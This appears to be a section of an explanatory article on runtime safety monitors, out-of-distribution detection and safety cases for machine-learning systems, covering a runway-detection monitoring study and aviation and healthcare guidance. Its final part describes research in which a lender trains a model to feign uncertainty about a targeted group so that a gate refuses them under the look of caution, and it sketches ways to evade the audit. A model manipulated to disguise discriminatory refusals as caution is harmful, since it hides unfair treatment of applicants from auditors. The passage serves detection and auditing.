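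Some error detectors include an OOD check. The *Risk Advisor* in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) is a separate model that predicts where a classifier will fail. In a synthetic test with shifted data, its epistemic uncertainty picked out the points far from the training data, so it served as something close to an OOD score for errors the Risk Advisor couldn't have learned to predict.

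Guérin and colleagues accept much of this. They propose a new way to evaluate gates, not a new kind of gate, and they want the tests to include OOD cases. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues add that a gate may catch errors from one cause and miss those from another, so its tests should cover every threat that a safety analysis identifies.

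They also distinguish threats by what can be done about them. If a camera image is noisy, a second sensor may supply a better one, but a better image won't help if the object belongs to an unknown class. Similarly, in a hospital, repeating a blood test can correct a faulty value, but it can't make a child suitable for a model trained on adults.

### Three monitors on a landing system

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor, including OOD and error monitors, on the same model, which finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The model was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the main test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways. A prediction counted as wrong if the model missed the runway or placed its bounding box badly.

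The three monitors run one after another:

1. The operating-domain monitor is a range rule. It checks the aircraft's position and angle against fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway.
2. The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
3. The error monitor looks at the model's internal outputs for each runway it detects. It rejects the prediction if these fall outside the ranges seen for correct detections in training.

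The researchers used three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). Safety gain is the share of all images on which a monitor stops a wrong prediction. Residual hazard is the share on which a wrong prediction gets through, and availability cost is the share on which the monitor refuses a correct one. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the error rate among the accepted images.

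| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors cuts the residual hazard by almost half, mostly because the system refuses 41% of the images. The monitors stop wrong predictions on 9.7% of images, compared with 8.2% if the same number were refused at random. When the system gives an answer, it is wrong 17.7% of the time, only slightly less often than without monitors. Dario and colleagues take the reduction in hazard as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but adding the OOD monitor to the other two leads to more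 refusals without making predictions on the accepted images any more reliable.

The OOD monitor was much more useful on corrupted images. The researchers applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths each. The table shows four of the 15 combinations, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Wrong predictions | Stopped by OOD monitor | Stopped by error monitor | Correct predictions refused by OOD monitor |
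|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 18.4% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 9.4% | 57.9% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 5.0% | 31.1% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 13.4% |

The results under strong noise best support the reply to Guérin and colleagues. The model was wrong on four in five images, and the error monitor caught very few of these errors. The OOD monitor stopped every wrong prediction, but only by rejecting every image. It also rejected every image with medium defocus blur, where most of the predictions were correct. Frosted blur seems to have changed the OOD monitor's four measurements very little, so the monitor missed most of the errors there.

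The experiment tested only one error monitor, and that monitor's design may explain part of the failure. It checks the runways that the model detects, so it may have nothing to check when noise makes the model miss the runway. Another error monitor might do better. Dario and colleagues conclude that the combined monitors still reject too many correct predictions for use in safety-critical systems.

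### Where a detector fits in a safety case

Engineers usually approve a system on the basis of a safety case rather than one component's test results. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues describe four points at which OOD detection can support that argument.

When engineers specify the system, they can set a measurable target for the detector, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate. When they collect data, a detector can reveal conditions that the training set doesn't cover. Before release, it can help find inputs that the model handles poorly, and engineers can use the results to help decide whether to release the model. After deployment, it checks whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, and its alerts can lead engineers to retrain the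 model. They then have to update the detector and the safety case as well.

The safety case covers only the operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, which differs from the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside that domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data did cover. In that case the fault is in the model, and the input may not look unusual.

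The training data can also extend beyond the operating domain. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images of runways and found that 36% fell outside the landing system's intended conditions. They removed these images before training. A detector fitted on the full set would have learned to accept images from outside those conditions.

A gate therefore needs to check each case against the model's intended use and its training data separately. For a hospital model meant only for adults, an age rule checks the intended use, even if the training data included some children's records by mistake. If the Rotterdam hospital started performing heart surgery, its new patients might well fall within the model's stated use, but the training data would include no patients like them. An OOD detector or a specific rule would have to catch them.

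Fixed rules can only check what the system records. The landing system's operating domain excludes fog, but the dataset contains no weather information, so the operating-domain monitor couldn't enforce this limit. The OOD monitor detected some of the fog from its effect on the image.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating "OOD" as a synonym for "unsafe". A system may handle an unfamiliar case well, but the safety case gives no assurance that it will. That lack of assurance is a reason to stop some correct predictions that an error detector would pass. The difference between "OOD" and "unsafe" also means that a good detection rate proves little about safety until engineers show what happens after a flag and how often missed cases lead to harm.

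### What official guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the idea of an operating domain to machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper defines the domain as the conditions in which a component should work as designed, including limits on place, time of day and environment. Dario and colleagues cite EASA among the authorities that stress the need for OOD monitoring.

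According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance on monitoring covers the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. Methods already exist for the first two. For the third, the paper proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features the model relies on are missing. It calls this out-of-model-scope detection, but Guérin and colleagues use that term for detecting any input the model gets wrong.

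FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for healthcare, addresses similar issues. Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025) draw on it in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* to advise animal laboratories. They recommend evaluating a system's run-time monitors, bias, calibration and robustness before it reaches the clinic. Following Guérin and colleagues, they also suggest measuring how many errors a monitor catches and misses, and how many correct predictions it rejects.

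These documents are guidance, and they leave developers to decide how good a gate must be. In 2025, Hodge and colleagues were still calling for a standard that defines how to measure and verify OOD detection. Without one, two developers can report that they monitor for unusual inputs even if one gate refuses 1% of ordinary cases and the other refuses 30%.

### When reviewers stop looking

A flag protects a patient only if somebody acts on it. In the opening example, a reviewer sees about 12 false alarms for every OOD case. After a dozen false alarms in a row, the reviewer may start approving the model's predictions without looking closely. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms lead operators to distrust a detector.

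If reviewers properly examine only half of the flags, the gate stops 200 of the 500 OOD cases instead of 400. A less sensitive gate could then do better. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the detection rate to 60% and the false alarm rate to 1%. The gate would flag 1,295 cases, including 300 that are OOD. If the lighter workload lets reviewers properly examine 90% of the flags, the gate stops 270 OOD cases. The 50% and 90% review rates are invented, but a hospital could measure its own rate by adding a few known OOD records to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

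People can also trust a gate too much. Pacholec and colleagues define automation bias as excessive trust in a system despite contrary evidence, such as a physical examination, and automation complacency as relying on a system so much that one's own skills decline. A doctor who knows that a gate checks every record may assume that an unflagged patient is suitable for the model. The gate in the example passes 100 OOD patients, who could then receive less scrutiny than they would have without the gate. The net benefit formula leaves out this harm, so a hospital that suspects it should subtract it.

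Staff can keep responding to alerts, as nurses did with the San Diego sepsis system. But those alerts were infrequent and indicated a high risk of sepsis, which gives a nurse a clearer reason to act than a message that a record looks unusual.

### Refusals that only look like caution

An operator can also abuse a gate. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender instead makes its model uncertain about them. The system then refuses to decide, apparently out of caution, and sends them into a long manual review.

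The researchers built such a model to show that this is possible. Outside the targeted group, training works as usual. Inside it, training pushes the probabilities towards

correct label: ε + (1 − ε)/C  
every other label: (1 − ε)/C

where C is the number of labels and ε is a small number that keeps the correct label on top. With two labels and ε = 0.2, the model learns to give the correct label 60% and the other 40%. It still picks the right answer, but a gate that requires 70% confidence will refuse the case.

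In one test, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The manipulation targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. It lowered the model's confidence for this group, but accuracy on them stayed at about 94%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not have detected the problem.

The proposed audit checks calibration instead. The auditor sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A model that assigns 60% confidence to predictions that are nearly always right is miscalibrated. For the loan model, the average gap across all bins rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and the gap in the targeted bin was 11.4 points. The audit applies its limit to each bin separately because a small group barely affects the average.

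A dishonest lender could give the auditor a different model or invent the confidence scores. To prevent this, the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to one model, then proves that this model's calibration gaps on the reference data are below the limit. The auditor never sees the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per record for the loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 records. For a network that estimates age from photographs, it took 333 seconds per image, so 1,000 images would take almost four days.

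The audit works only if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group. Models are often badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating it as a reason to investigate. They tested the audit only on neural networks.

A lender could cheat more easily with a gate based on distance, and this audit wouldn't detect it. The lender could leave young applicants out of the detector's reference data, or give age a large weight in the distance. The gate would then flag young applicants as unusual while the model's confidence stayed calibrated. To catch this, an auditor would need to compare refusal rates between groups and check the withheld predictions against real outcomes. If those predictions are as accurate as the rest, the lender has to explain the refusals. The outcomes may have to come from other lenders,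 because this lender has no repayment record for an applicant it never lent to.
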